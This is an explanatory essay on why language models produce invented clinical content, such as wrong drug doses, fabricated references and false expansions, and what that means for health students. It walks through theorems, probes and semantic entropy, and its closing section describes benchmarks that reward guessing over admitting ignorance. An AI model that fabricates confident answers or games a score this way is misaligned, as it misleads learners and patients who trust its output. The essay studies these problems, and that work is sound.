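# Plausible text, true statements and the risk of invented clinical content in health education

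## How language models produce text, and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and writes by choosing among them. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are assistants built on such models, and people learning to treat patients use them to look things up, revise and practise. Nearly everything these assistants write is fluent, whether or not it is true. Researchers use the word hallucination for a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. When the statement concerns a dose or a treatment protocol, and the reader is a student who does not yet know the right answer, the error can affect a patient's treatment. The question of how much adrenaline to inject into the thigh muscle of an adult with anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, illustrates how such errors arise.

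### From the question to the dose

Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe how a language model answers a question in their widely used textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*. The program first joins the question to standing instructions from the developer. It splits the combined text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a neural network, a large set of simple calculations whose settings, called weights, come from training. The network produces a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network on the longer text, repeating these steps until it picks a special token that marks the end of the answer.

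In this example, the model has generated "The dose is" so far. The probabilities below are invented, and a real dose usually takes several tokens, but the principle is the same.

| Candidate | Invented probability | Where writers use this figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mg | 0.62 | Anaphylaxis in adults, into the muscle |
| 0.3 mg | 0.21 | A common adult auto-injector |
| 1 mg | 0.14 | Cardiac arrest, into a vein |
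| 5 mg | 0.03 | A swollen airway, breathed in as a mist |

All four figures are real adrenaline doses, and 0.5 mg is the standard answer to this question. The probabilities measure plausibility, or how well each figure fits the patterns in the text the model learned from. They do not measure whether the figure is right for the patient, and the loop has no step in which the program checks the dose in a formulary, the reference work a pharmacist would use.

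If the program always picks the most likely token, it writes 0.5 mg. Many systems instead pick at random, with better odds for likelier tokens. If the odds simply match the tokens' probabilities, about one answer in seven would read 1 mg. This randomness is why the same question may get different answers, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains. A wrong token also affects the rest of the answer, because later tokens depend on the text before them. An answer that begins with the cardiac-arrest dose may well go on to give the cardiac-arrest route and timing, and will read as coherent advice.

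Plausible text is often true. Jurafsky and Martin note that a good model, asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, gives a high probability to "Charles" and then to "Darwin", because its training text contains many questions with their answers. Adrenaline is also well covered. Problems arise when the training text contains little about a subject. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot, asked for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, gave three different titles, all wrong. The infant dose of a rarely used drug is probably also sparsely covered.

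### What later training adds

An assistant in 2026 runs the same loop, but its model has gone through several stages of training, and other software now surrounds the loop.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts the next token across billions of tokens of web pages and books, and after each wrong prediction the training program adjusts the weights to make the right token more likely. OpenAI points out that nothing in this text labels statements as true or false. A model that has only been pretrained does not reliably answer requests. Jurafsky and Martin reprint the output of an early one that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with another request, to explain gravity to a six-year-old. Developers therefore continue with instruction tuning, further training on many thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses.

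Human feedback comes next. People (or other models) compare two candidate responses, and developers use reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens behavior that earns a reward, to make the model more likely to produce the preferred kind. The preferred response may be false. In one of the textbook's sample pairs, the preferred reply to a question about ketchup states that Americans call all bottled processed foods "smoothies". In another, the rejected reply is an admission of not knowing what malaria is. A further stage of reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check automatically, especially in mathematics, and trains the model to work through a problem in steps before it answers.

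Models can also be given retrieval, which fetches documents for them to answer from, and tools such as search engines, calculators and databases. Technically, this is a small change that adds tool calls to the set of tokens the model can generate. It matters a good deal for the adrenaline question, because an assistant with search switched on may have the text of a formulary page in its input when it reaches the dose. But unless the product always searches, the look-up happens only when the model generates the call. The model also still writes the final figure token by token.

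### Hallucination and its kinds

OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Medical writers tend to include unsupported statements as well, as Heydari and Sadat Alavi (2026) do in their review, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*. The wider definition suits medicine because a claim without evidence can mislead people long before anyone shows it to be false. An unqualified answer of "1 mg" to the adrenaline question is a hallucination under either definition.

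A fabrication is a hallucination with invented content, such as a dose, guideline, disease or reference that does not exist. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) gives the example of a response that describes a named clinical protocol in detail and without caveat, although no such protocol exists.

A factual error is a statement that contradicts facts about the world. The 2023 infectious-disease paper *Black Box Warning* describes a treatment plan that GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, produced for a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain. The plan started antiretroviral drugs immediately, although a randomised trial had already found that this raises mortality compared with waiting. Antiretroviral drugs are real and patients with HIV need them, so nothing in the plan was invented. The timing was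 wrong, but the plan looked sound to a non-specialist.

A faithfulness error contradicts, or adds to, a document supplied to the model. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a paper on clinical notes that models draft from recorded consultations, gives an example in which the patient states that there is no family history, but the note records a family history of diabetes. The entry would be unfaithful to the consultation even if the patient was mistaken and the entry was true. The categories overlap. A drug allergy that appears in a discharge summary but not in the patient's record is a faithfulness error and probably a fabrication too.

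Some definitions of hallucination are much broader. Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026), in *Do No Harm?*, separate factual from faithfulness errors in much the same way, but they also count incomplete or irrelevant answers as hallucinations. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* splits medical hallucination into seven categories, including faulty reasoning and failure to follow instructions, so the term covers almost any mistake a model can make.

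### The quarrel over the word

The term "hallucination" came from psychology, where it means a perception that feels real but has no external cause. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) explains that the word was borrowed because the faulty text seemed to rest on a real source but did not. The standard definition at the time was text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source provided, which is roughly a faithfulness error. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) observes that researchers kept using the word after ChatGPT appeared, although the problem it described now had different characteristics.

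Psychiatrists in particular dislike the term "hallucination". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that a model has no sensory experience and so cannot perceive things that are not there. They prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for false details that a patient supplies without recognising them as false, as happens in dementia and after some brain injuries. They concede that fewer people know the word. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023), in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*, worry that the term stigmatises people who do hallucinate and propose "AI misinformation" instead. *Confabulation* (2024) sets out the case for "confabulation" but grants that both it and "hallucination" come from psychiatry and liken the machine to a person.

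"Hallucination" has its faults, but people know the word, and replacing it with "confabulation" would not settle the matter because researchers already use that term in conflicting ways. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* restricts it to answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they vary with irrelevant details such as the random draw. For example, a model asked for the molecular target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right variant of a protein (KRAS G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (G12D), which counts as a confabulation under this definition. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use the word for nearly the opposite, an error that persists under every rephrasing and setting they try. If some rewording or another draw produces the correct answer, as with sotorasib, they call the error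 a "semantic illusion".

### Why the rates are hard to compare

Definitions of hallucination matter most when someone quotes a percentage. *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP* (Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 171 practitioners and called for explicit definitions. Two years later, Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they asked, 23 thought researchers should keep hallucination separate from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so. Without that separation, "I am not sure, perhaps 1 mg" can score the same as "1 mg", though the hedge gives the student a reason to check.

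*Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) reviews 64 evaluations in which people judged hallucinations. Most compared the output with the source text, and only seven papers compared it with outside knowledge. Figures from that literature measure how closely a model keeps to a document, and they have little bearing on whether a dose produced without any document is correct.

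The measured rate of hallucination depends on what is counted, even when the answers are the same. Allaf and Ozcan put 100 orthodontic questions to five models and obtained 500 answers. When they counted every citation that their software could not verify as a hallucination, 89.8% of the answers contained at least one. When they counted a citation only if the completed database searches returned no record of it, the figure was 74.2%. Errors that could change a treatment decision appeared in 13.0% of the answers. The models also differed less on this clinical measure, with rates of 10–16%, compared with 73–100% on the broadest count. None of these figures is a rate for ordinary use, because 45 of the questions contained something non-existent and the models had no search or other tools. Allaf and Ozcan also decided themselves which errors counted as clinical.

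Clinical notes show the same effect. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, a model acting as judge compared notes with the transcripts of 100 consultations. The mean hallucination rate was 35.2% when the model was told to flag anything the transcript did not state outright, and 9.1% when its instructions allowed reasonable medical inference. The paper comes from Augnito, which makes clinical documentation software and has an obvious interest in the lower number, but human annotators found a similar rate of 10.4%.

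Hallucination rates also depend on the denominator. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* reports 42 hallucinations, of which 19 were wrong dosing advice and 16 were invented drug interactions. That is 19.7% of the 213 prescriptions the model reviewed, or 42% of the 101 warnings it raised. *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems*, a study of advice on heart failure, uses the whole response as its unit, so a long answer with one misleading sentence counts as much as one that is wrong throughout.

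### Where the text enters health education

Health education here means the training of medical, nursing, pharmacy and allied health students and of junior clinicians. Generated text enters this training at many points. Heydari and Sadat Alavi list clinical scenarios, simulation activities, question generation, feedback and explanations of concepts. Only five of their 21 sources were empirical, so the list is better evidence of what educators have in mind than of what happens in classrooms.

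The uses differ in who can catch an error before it reaches the learner. A student who asks an assistant study questions reads the answers alone. Teachers who generate case vignettes (short written patient histories), simulation scenarios or exam items can have a colleague read them first, though if nobody notices a false answer key, a whole year group will be marked wrongly. Flashcards reduce a claim to a line or two, which students then review repeatedly for weeks. When the model plays a patient in live conversation, nobody can review the wording in advance, and the model may mention a drug or symptom that is not in the teacher's case.

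Opinions on fabrication by language models fall into four broad groups. Some researchers think it follows from the training objective itself, and a few have proved theorems to that effect. Others, including OpenAI's, blame incentives, chiefly tests that reward a guess over an admission of ignorance, and expect better scoring to reduce fabrication. Many clinicians and educators are more concerned with the setting, because a learner who cannot yet recognise an invented dose may remember it and later give it. Others think the benefits of on-demand explanation, practice and feedback outweigh this risk, provided that someone checks what matters.

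## The view that fabrication follows from the training objective

Pretraining rewards only good prediction of the next token, so some researchers conclude that fabrication is the expected result. They argue that a program built to continue text plausibly will keep doing so when it has no facts to draw on. Philosophers have used this argument to describe the kind of speech such a program produces, and computer scientists have proved theorems about how often that speech must be false.

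### Speech without regard for truth

The philosophical version of this view starts from *On Bullshit* (Frankfurt, 1988), an essay about ordinary human talk. Frankfurt retells a story about Fania Pascal, a friend of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. When Pascal was unwell, she said she felt like a run-over dog, and Wittgenstein was disgusted because she could not know how a run-over dog feels. She did feel bad, so she was not lying. On Frankfurt's reading, her fault was describing her feeling without caring whether the description was correct. He considers this "indifference to how things really are" the essence of bullshit.

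A liar has to keep track of the truth to steer people away from it, but a bullshitter can ignore it and may well say something true. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which can be an exact copy of the real thing because its fault lies in how it was made.

The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater apply this account to chatbots in *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, a Scientific American article for general readers. They too reject the word "hallucination", because they say true and false answers come from the same process, which involves no attempt to get things right. On this view, "0.5 mg" would be as much bullshit as "1 mg" in answer to the adrenaline question, even though it is correct.

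Frankfurt's bullshitter also hides a lack of interest in whether the words are true, but a program may have nothing to hide. Hicks, Humphries and Slater therefore distinguish two kinds of bullshit. As Wyatt explains in *Output first*, a talk on this debate, "hard" bullshit involves an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, and "soft" bullshit does not. Hicks and colleagues hold that chatbots produce at least the soft kind.

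The main reply is that indifference is itself a state of mind. People who do not care whether a statement is true are capable of caring. Gunkel and Coghlan, whose objections Wyatt summarises, point out that it is highly contentious whether a language model has that capacity, so the comparison with a careless speaker treats the program as a kind of person. Hicks, Humphries and Slater can answer that they mean only the absence of concern, but that is true of anything without a mind, including a rock. They then have to add that chatbots, unlike rocks, produce sentences that look like assertions, which makes their argument depend largely on how the output looks.

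Gunkel and Coghlan also object that models tuned for correctness seem to track the truth, and that the account condemns too much. Wyatt illustrates the second objection with two cases. In one, ChatGPT lists five philosophy articles, none of which exists. In the other, Claude reviews a draft paper and finds real flaws that the writer had missed. If every output is bullshit, the useful review is bullshit too. Wyatt would instead judge the output itself, and call an assertion made as part of an inquiry bullshit if it does nothing to further the inquiry's aims.

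This is closer to how people use the word, but it leaves out the part of Frankfurt's idea that matters most to a student. Anyone who can judge whether a stated dose furthers the inquiry already knows the correct dose. A student has to rely on the process that produced the answer, and we can ask how closely that process ties the text to the truth without considering psychology. Plausible text is often true, and later training on checked answers probably strengthens the link, but the link is statistical and its strength varies from fact to fact.

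### From judging statements to generating them

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) works out how loose the link between plausible text and true statements must be after pretraining. It starts with the most favourable case, in which the training text contains no errors. A perfect predictor trained on endless error-free text would never generate a falsehood, and neither would an untrained program that answered everything with "I don't know". The theorems concern models that learn from a large but finite collection of text, as real models do.

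The method compares generating statements with the simpler task of judging them. All the plausible statements in a field are sorted into valid and wrong ones. In a test called "is it valid?", half the items are valid statements from the same source as the training text, and half are wrong statements picked at random. Any language model can serve as the judge, because it already assigns a probability to every statement. A statement counts as valid if its probability is above one divided by the number of wrong statements.

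Theorem 1 links the two tasks:

Generative error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements ÷ wrong statements) − δ

The generative error rate is the probability that a text from the model is wrong. The misclassification rate is the share of test items that the model labels incorrectly. The next term is usually small, because there are far more ways to be wrong than right. For example, each person's birthday has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ (delta), measures miscalibration, which is the gap between how often statements above the cut-off occur in the source text and how often the model generates them.

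An invented example illustrates these terms. Suppose there are 100 drugs, each with 50 plausible doses, of which one is right. That makes 100 valid statements and 4,900 wrong ones. Medical writing mentions all the drugs equally often, but the model's training text covered only 80 of them. The model gives the correct dose for those 80. The other 20 drugs account for 20% of its statements, and for these it picks one of the 50 doses at random. The table compares this model with a second one that generates statements only about the 80 drugs it knows.

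| | Model that also covers the 20 unseen drugs | Model that keeps to the 80 known drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification rate | 10% | 10% |
| Twice that rate | 20% | 20% |
| Valid ÷ wrong statements | 2% | 2% |
| δ | 0% | 20% |
| Lower bound from Theorem 1 | 18% | None (below zero) |
| Actual rate of false statements | 19.6% | 0% |

Both models fail to recognise the right doses of the 20 unseen drugs. Those doses make up 20% of the valid statements but only 10% of the test, because valid statements are half of the test. This difference produces the factor of two. The bound also covers a model that makes the opposite error and labels a wrong dose valid. The model generates such a dose with a probability above 1 in 4,900, but the dose is only 1 in 9,800 of the test, so it again counts at least twice as much in the generated text.

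The two models differ only in calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Theorem 1 needs only a weak form of calibration, a match at a single cut-off. In the example, statements about the 80 known drugs make up 80% of medical writing. The first model generates them 80% of the time, so δ is zero. The second generates only these statements, so it avoids every error and the theorem places no limit on it.

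Pretraining pushes models towards the first column. A model of the second kind would predict new text badly because it would give no probability to true statements about the other 20 drugs. More generally, Kalai and colleagues show that whenever δ is not zero, the model could predict better by scaling the probabilities of all statements above the cut-off up or down together. Training makes these adjustments automatically, so δ should end up close to zero. Tests on pretrained models have found related forms of calibration. The bound therefore applies more firmly to models that are better at the pretraining task.

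The bound is higher for statements that are harder to judge. Spelling follows patterns, so a good model classifies it almost perfectly and rarely misspells a word. Letter counting also follows a pattern, but a model that processes text as tokens represents letters poorly and often miscounts. Birthdays follow no pattern, so no improvement to the model would let it work out a birthday missing from its training text.

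### Facts that appear only once

Theorem 3 gives a lower bound on the hallucination rate for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the answers to other questions, and that there is only one way to write it. It also assumes that every response in the source text is either the correct answer or an abstention. Under these assumptions, the hallucination rate is at least about the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the text.

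The argument uses a statistical estimate devised by Alan Turing. Someone who samples from a large collection can estimate how much of it remains unseen by counting the items that have turned up exactly once. If there are many, the next draw will often be something new. Facts that appear only once in a model's training data therefore matter mostly as an indication of how many facts are missing from it. The model's errors fall on those missing facts.

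Suppose the training text contains 1,000 mentions of doses, and 200 of them, or 20%, state a dose that appears nowhere else. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of new dosing questions will concern a dose that the text never gave. A calibrated model will answer these questions about as often as medical writers do, but it can only guess, so it will be wrong on roughly 20% of all dosing questions.

The full theorem subtracts three corrections from this simplified bound. The first is δ. The second is 2 divided by the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The third is (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N, where N is the number of training examples. At N = 1,000 the third correction is about 2.4, or 240 percentage points, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a collection of that size and the example only illustrates the idea. At 100 million mentions, with the same share seen only once, it shrinks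 to about 1.5 points. With 49 wrong doses per question, the second correction is about 4 points, which leaves a guaranteed minimum error rate of roughly 14% for a perfectly calibrated model. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some efficient training method produces a model with an error rate of at most about 20% here, so the bound is not far from what a calibrated model can achieve.

The theorem fits some familiar behaviour. Models rarely get a country's capital or Einstein's birthday wrong, because these facts appear many times in the training data. They do much worse on the birthday of someone whose dates appear in only one obituary.

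Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship directly, using an earlier version of the bound that Kalai and Vempala published in 2024. They trained bigram models, which are very simple language models that choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 statements listing an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. As the share of once-seen facts rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The second increase was only half as large, but miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts it. A bigram model only joins pairs it has already seen, so its false statements combine parts of true ones. The adrenaline answer that starts with the cardiac-arrest dose is probably the same kind of error on a larger scale.

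Miao and Kearns found the same direction of effect in larger models that they trained further on short biographies. They also deliberately broke the models' calibration by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which made the models overconfident about those examples. Hallucination fell by up to 40% with no loss of accuracy, though the drop was statistically significant in only six of eight set-ups. This is good evidence for the mechanism, since changing the miscalibration changed the error rate as the theory predicts. It is weaker evidence for any particular number, because the size of the effect varied widely between kinds of model. The two reviewers named in the published paper were Kalai and Vempala, who devised the bound.

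### Doses are not birthdays

Many doses follow rules, whereas knowing a thousand people's birthdays does not help predict the next one. A model that has learned "15 mg per kilogram" for paracetamol in children can produce 180 mg for a 12 kg child, even if no text has mentioned a child of that weight. Drugs of the same class often share a schedule, a typical range and a reason to reduce the dose in kidney disease. Theorem 3 assumes that answers are independent, so it does not apply here. Theorem 1 still applies, but the misclassification rate will be lower.

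The once-seen share therefore overstates the error rate for doses, perhaps by a lot. If rules determined the answer in three quarters of the unseen cases in the example above, the model would have to guess on about 5% of dosing questions instead of 20%. Guesses are also more often right when there are few candidates. Tablets come in a few strengths, and clinicians prefer round numbers, so a question may have only ten plausible wrong answers. The correction for wrong answers is then 2 ÷ 10, or 20 points, which cancels the bound. The model in the example would still be wrong about 18% of the time, but the theorem would no longer guarantee it.

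A model that applies general rules can make errors about drugs that are exceptions to them. Most tablets for long-term conditions are taken daily, but patients with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking it every day can kill them. Warnings about methotrexate are common, so a current model will very probably get it right. Errors are more likely with exceptions that appear in only one specialist guideline, because the training data contain many examples of the general pattern and little text that corrects it.

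These errors are also easier to believe. Readers have nothing to compare a wrong birthday with, but a wrong dose that follows from a real rule has the right units, a round number and a value within the usual range for the drug class. A careful student who checks it against what they know about similar drugs will find that it fits. So regularity probably makes false doses rarer than false birthdays but harder to catch, and the theorems measure only how often errors occur.

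Good coverage in the training data does not guarantee accuracy either, because the theorems set only a minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues give the example of references, which models have been notorious for inventing. Publications tend to appear many times, on personal web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists, so the share seen only once should be low. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do, a fault similar to miscounting letters. A model can get a weight-based dose wrong in a similar way if it applies the right rule but multiplies incorrectly.

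### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes a separate and much stronger claim, that no language model of any design can be free of hallucination. The proof is by diagonalisation, the technique Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

One formal argument assumes a world in which every possible question has exactly one correct answer. A model hallucinates in this world if, however much training it has had, it answers at least one question incorrectly. Suppose all the models in some class, at every stage of their training, are put in one list, and all the possible questions in another. The correct answer to the first question is defined as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question as something other than the second model's answer, and so on.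 Every model is then wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each question is instead defined to differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, every model is wrong infinitely many times. The argument works for any program that computes its answers, so it also applies to bigger models, models trained on more data, and models that check their own work.

The proof is valid, but its scope is limited. Xu and colleagues define "truth" as a function built to contradict the models, whereas the correct dose of adrenaline does not depend on what any model answers. The argument also needs infinitely many questions, but a formulary is a finite table, which a trivial program can reproduce without error. The tasks that Xu and colleagues list as prone to hallucination are computationally hard, such as listing every string of a given length or deciding whether a logical formula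 can be true. They acknowledge that their result does not account for errors on problems within a model's computational reach, and looking up a dose is one of those problems.

The definition also treats a model that gives one wrong answer ever the same as one that is constantly wrong, so it doesn't measure how often a model hallucinates. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove a somewhat stronger version of the negative result. They then prove, in the same setting, that the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily close to zero, given enough good training data, a suitable training method and some prior knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be. Both results can hold because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. For example, there are infinitely many possible questions more than a million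 words long, but people almost never ask one.

Suzuki and colleagues conclude that when hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument. That seems right, though their positive result is about as remote from clinical practice as the negative one. The positive result is that a model will be accurate if there is enough data, and there may not be enough on the infant dose of a rarely used drug. The once-seen bound is more useful here because it relates the error rate to the amount of text available.

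Xu and colleagues prove that every language model errs somewhere, and they conclude that models should not make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids such as a knowledge base, guardrails or human control. This rule may be sensible, but the case for it rests on measured error rates and the harm a wrong dose does, because the proof would apply equally to a model that made one mistake in a billion answers.

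### What the theorems leave open

Kalai and colleagues' bounds describe a model at the end of pretraining. The assistants that students use to revise for a pharmacology exam have also been through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, which can break the calibration on which the bounds depend. Kalai and colleagues expect this, writing that a well-behaved assistant "should be poorly calibrated" in the sense of Theorem 1. Search and other tools also change the situation. Xu and colleagues say that their theorem for models in general does not cover a model that can consult outside knowledge.

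Abstention matters even more. Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as a valid response, and Xu and colleagues accept that a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering. In the example of the 100 drugs, a model could give doses for the 80 it knows, decline for the other 20 and make no errors. It would be miscalibrated, because medical writing does state those 20 doses, but a student would have no reason to mind.

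Adding more admissions of ignorance to the pretraining text would not be enough to produce such a model, because the bounds hold even when the text contains many such admissions. A pretrained model learns to abstain on a given question about as often as writers do, and people who write about a drug's dose mostly know it. The model needs to abstain when it does not know the answer itself, even if most writers do.

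The mathematics does not prevent an assistant from admitting ignorance, and the probabilities may even help. In the example, nearly all the probability for a known drug sits on one dose, while for an unseen drug it spreads evenly over 50. The contrast will be less clear with real doses, because a rule borrowed from related drugs can concentrate the probability on a single wrong figure. In many cases, though, the probabilities should still help distinguish known drugs from unseen ones. Whether an assistant uses this information depends on its later training, and Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual ways of scoring models reward a guess over an admission of ignorance.

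## The view that fabrication comes from incentives and can be reduced

OpenAI says hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. To abstain reliably, a model needs some internal signal of which answers it doesn't know, and training that makes it act on that signal. Supporters of this view think current models already have at least a rough signal, and they blame developers' scoring methods for how often it has no effect on what the models write.

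### Signals inside the model

As a model processes text, each layer of its neural network produces long lists of numbers. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these lists. They feed the model statements they know to be true or false, record the numbers and search for a rule that separates the two groups. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds the results and compares the total with a cut-off. If the rule also works on new statements, the numbers carry information related to truth, whatever the model writes.

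The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports 0.904–0.925 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and at least 0.997 on HaluEval-QA, another general test. The near-perfect HaluEval-QA result is somewhat suspect, because the probe may have learned how false answers in that test tend to be worded.

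A probe can also find information that the model never uses. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of the time, either answers a question or declines. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to a recognisable concept. The features for "can't answer the question" are active by default whenever the text has the form of a conversation with an assistant. Features for known names suppress this default refusal, so the model answers a question about which sport Michael Jordan plays. An unknown name leaves the refusal in place. Many hallucinations may occur when a name is familiar enough to turn off the refusal but the model doesn't have the answer.

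If the same holds for medicines, the risk of fabrication is highest when the drug is well known but the question is rarely discussed, such as the infant dose of a drug that doctors mostly give to adults.

Other researchers found similar signals in other models and altered them directly. This let them make a chat model refuse questions about well-known people and things, or invent details about unknown ones that it would otherwise have declined to discuss. They had found the signals in the pretrained version of the model, so later training seems to have attached refusals to a distinction that was already there. This is good support for the incentive view, because it means that later training can build on that distinction. Anthropic's evidence is more selective, because the team published the cases where its tracing succeeded and acknowledged many others where it explained little.

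### Agreement across repeated answers

Probing requires access to a model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep private for their leading models. But anyone can ask the same question ten times. The 2024 paper that restricted "confabulation" to arbitrary errors turned this idea into a measure called semantic entropy. A program samples several answers and sorts them into groups that mean the same thing. The spread across the groups is the entropy:

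H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of the answers that fall into each group.

Suppose ten answers to the adrenaline question all give the standard dose, some as "0.5 mg" and some as "500 micrograms". They form a single group, so H is 0. Ten answers about the infant dose of a rarely used drug might split 4, 3 and 3 between three figures, which makes H about 1.09, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three groups. A product could withhold any answer whose entropy is above a chosen cut-off, and *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as this kind of safety gate.

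The method works when a model that doesn't know the answer gives scattered answers, but fails when the model is consistently wrong. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) points out that agreement shows only how likely an answer is relative to the model's other answers, which can differ greatly from its real-world likelihood. The gap is wider in medicine because there is much more data on common diseases than on rare ones. A model that wrongly applied the usual daily schedule to a drug taken weekly might give the same dangerous answer ten times, with an entropy of zero.

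Averaging the probabilities of the tokens in a single answer takes less computation but has a different fault, because easily predicted tokens can hide an unlikely one. In an example from *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, a model wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", written as five tokens. The first token, "Ant", had a low probability, but the other four were easy to predict once it was there. The average was 0.754, which looks like reasonable confidence in the diagnosis.

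### Tests on medical questions

Much of the early work on these signals used general knowledge. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested probes on medical facts. They took 500 questions from MedQA, which are in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and paired each with its correct answer and one wrong option. They trained linear probes on four open models with 2–8 billion weights. The mean AUROC was 0.775. At the standard cut-off, the probes classified about 70% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% by chance.

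The researchers then changed one condition at a time to see whether the signal survived.

| What changed after the probe's training | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style (patient's words, clinical shorthand, internet slang) | 0.10 |
| Source of questions: MMLU-medical, another exam-style set | 0.12 |
| Source of questions: MedMCQA, from Indian entrance exams | 0.21 |

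On MedMCQA the probes were barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.52–0.60. Rewriting a sample of the questions in MedQA style made almost no difference, so question format does not explain the result. Mishra and colleagues suspect the cause is how MedMCQA's writers constructed the wrong options. If so, a probe partly learns to recognize a particular kind of wrong answer. Fabricated doses are another kind, and the study did not test errors that models generate themselves.

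The probes did at least as well on rare diseases as on common ones, which is encouraging given how little text covers rare diseases, although the researchers identified the rare ones with a rough keyword search. But the probes tended to reject correct statements that contained a negation, and many medical warnings begin with "do not". Their raw scores were also badly calibrated. Mishra and colleagues conclude that probes of this quality are not sufficient for monitoring systems that patients use.

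The probes outperformed a simple check of agreement across repeated answers by 0.06–0.11. But on the two larger models, they had no real advantage over asking the model whether the answer was correct and reading the probability it gave to "Yes". Some of the signal is therefore available without specialised tools, and it may be stronger in today's leading models, which are far larger than those in this study.

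Semantic entropy is better regarded in medicine. *Calibrated?* (2026) cites two earlier studies in calling it the most consistently calibrated uncertainty method for clinical questions. But the paper is about how mentioning a patient's sexual orientation or religion distorts the accuracy and confidence of models' answers, so even semantic entropy can shift with details that often don't affect the right answer.

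Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested whether models act on their uncertainty. They took multiple-choice medical questions and removed a key clinical detail, added an option to abstain, or did both. Models abstained most when the detail was missing and the option was there. Larger models and step-by-step prompting brought little improvement. Offering the option generally raised a model's measured uncertainty far more than removing the detail did. This fits the incentive view, because a small change in what the test allows produced a large change in behaviour. It also exposes a weakness, since a missing clinical fact ought to matter more than an extra answer option. Similarly, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, found that as they made the clinical information more uncertain, accuracy fell but the models' confidence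 did not properly track it.

Models carry information about their own likely errors on medical questions, but in the 2026 tests this signal was much weaker and transferred less well than the general benchmarks suggest. A check based on it would catch some fabricated doses and miss many others.

### Why guessing wins

Even a weak signal would let a model decline its least certain answers. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. The intended answer was the Production Guild of Great Britain. Each assistant gave a different wrong expansion, such as ChatGPT's "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", and none said that it did not know.

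Kalai and colleagues compare a model that fabricates to a student guessing on a hard exam question. Most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has 50 equally plausible doses to choose from, a guess earns 0.02 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero. Guessing is the better strategy however poor the odds, and over thousands of questions the model that guesses finishes ahead. Developers use these scores to choose training data, methods and versions, so a tendency to guess can spread without anyone wanting it.

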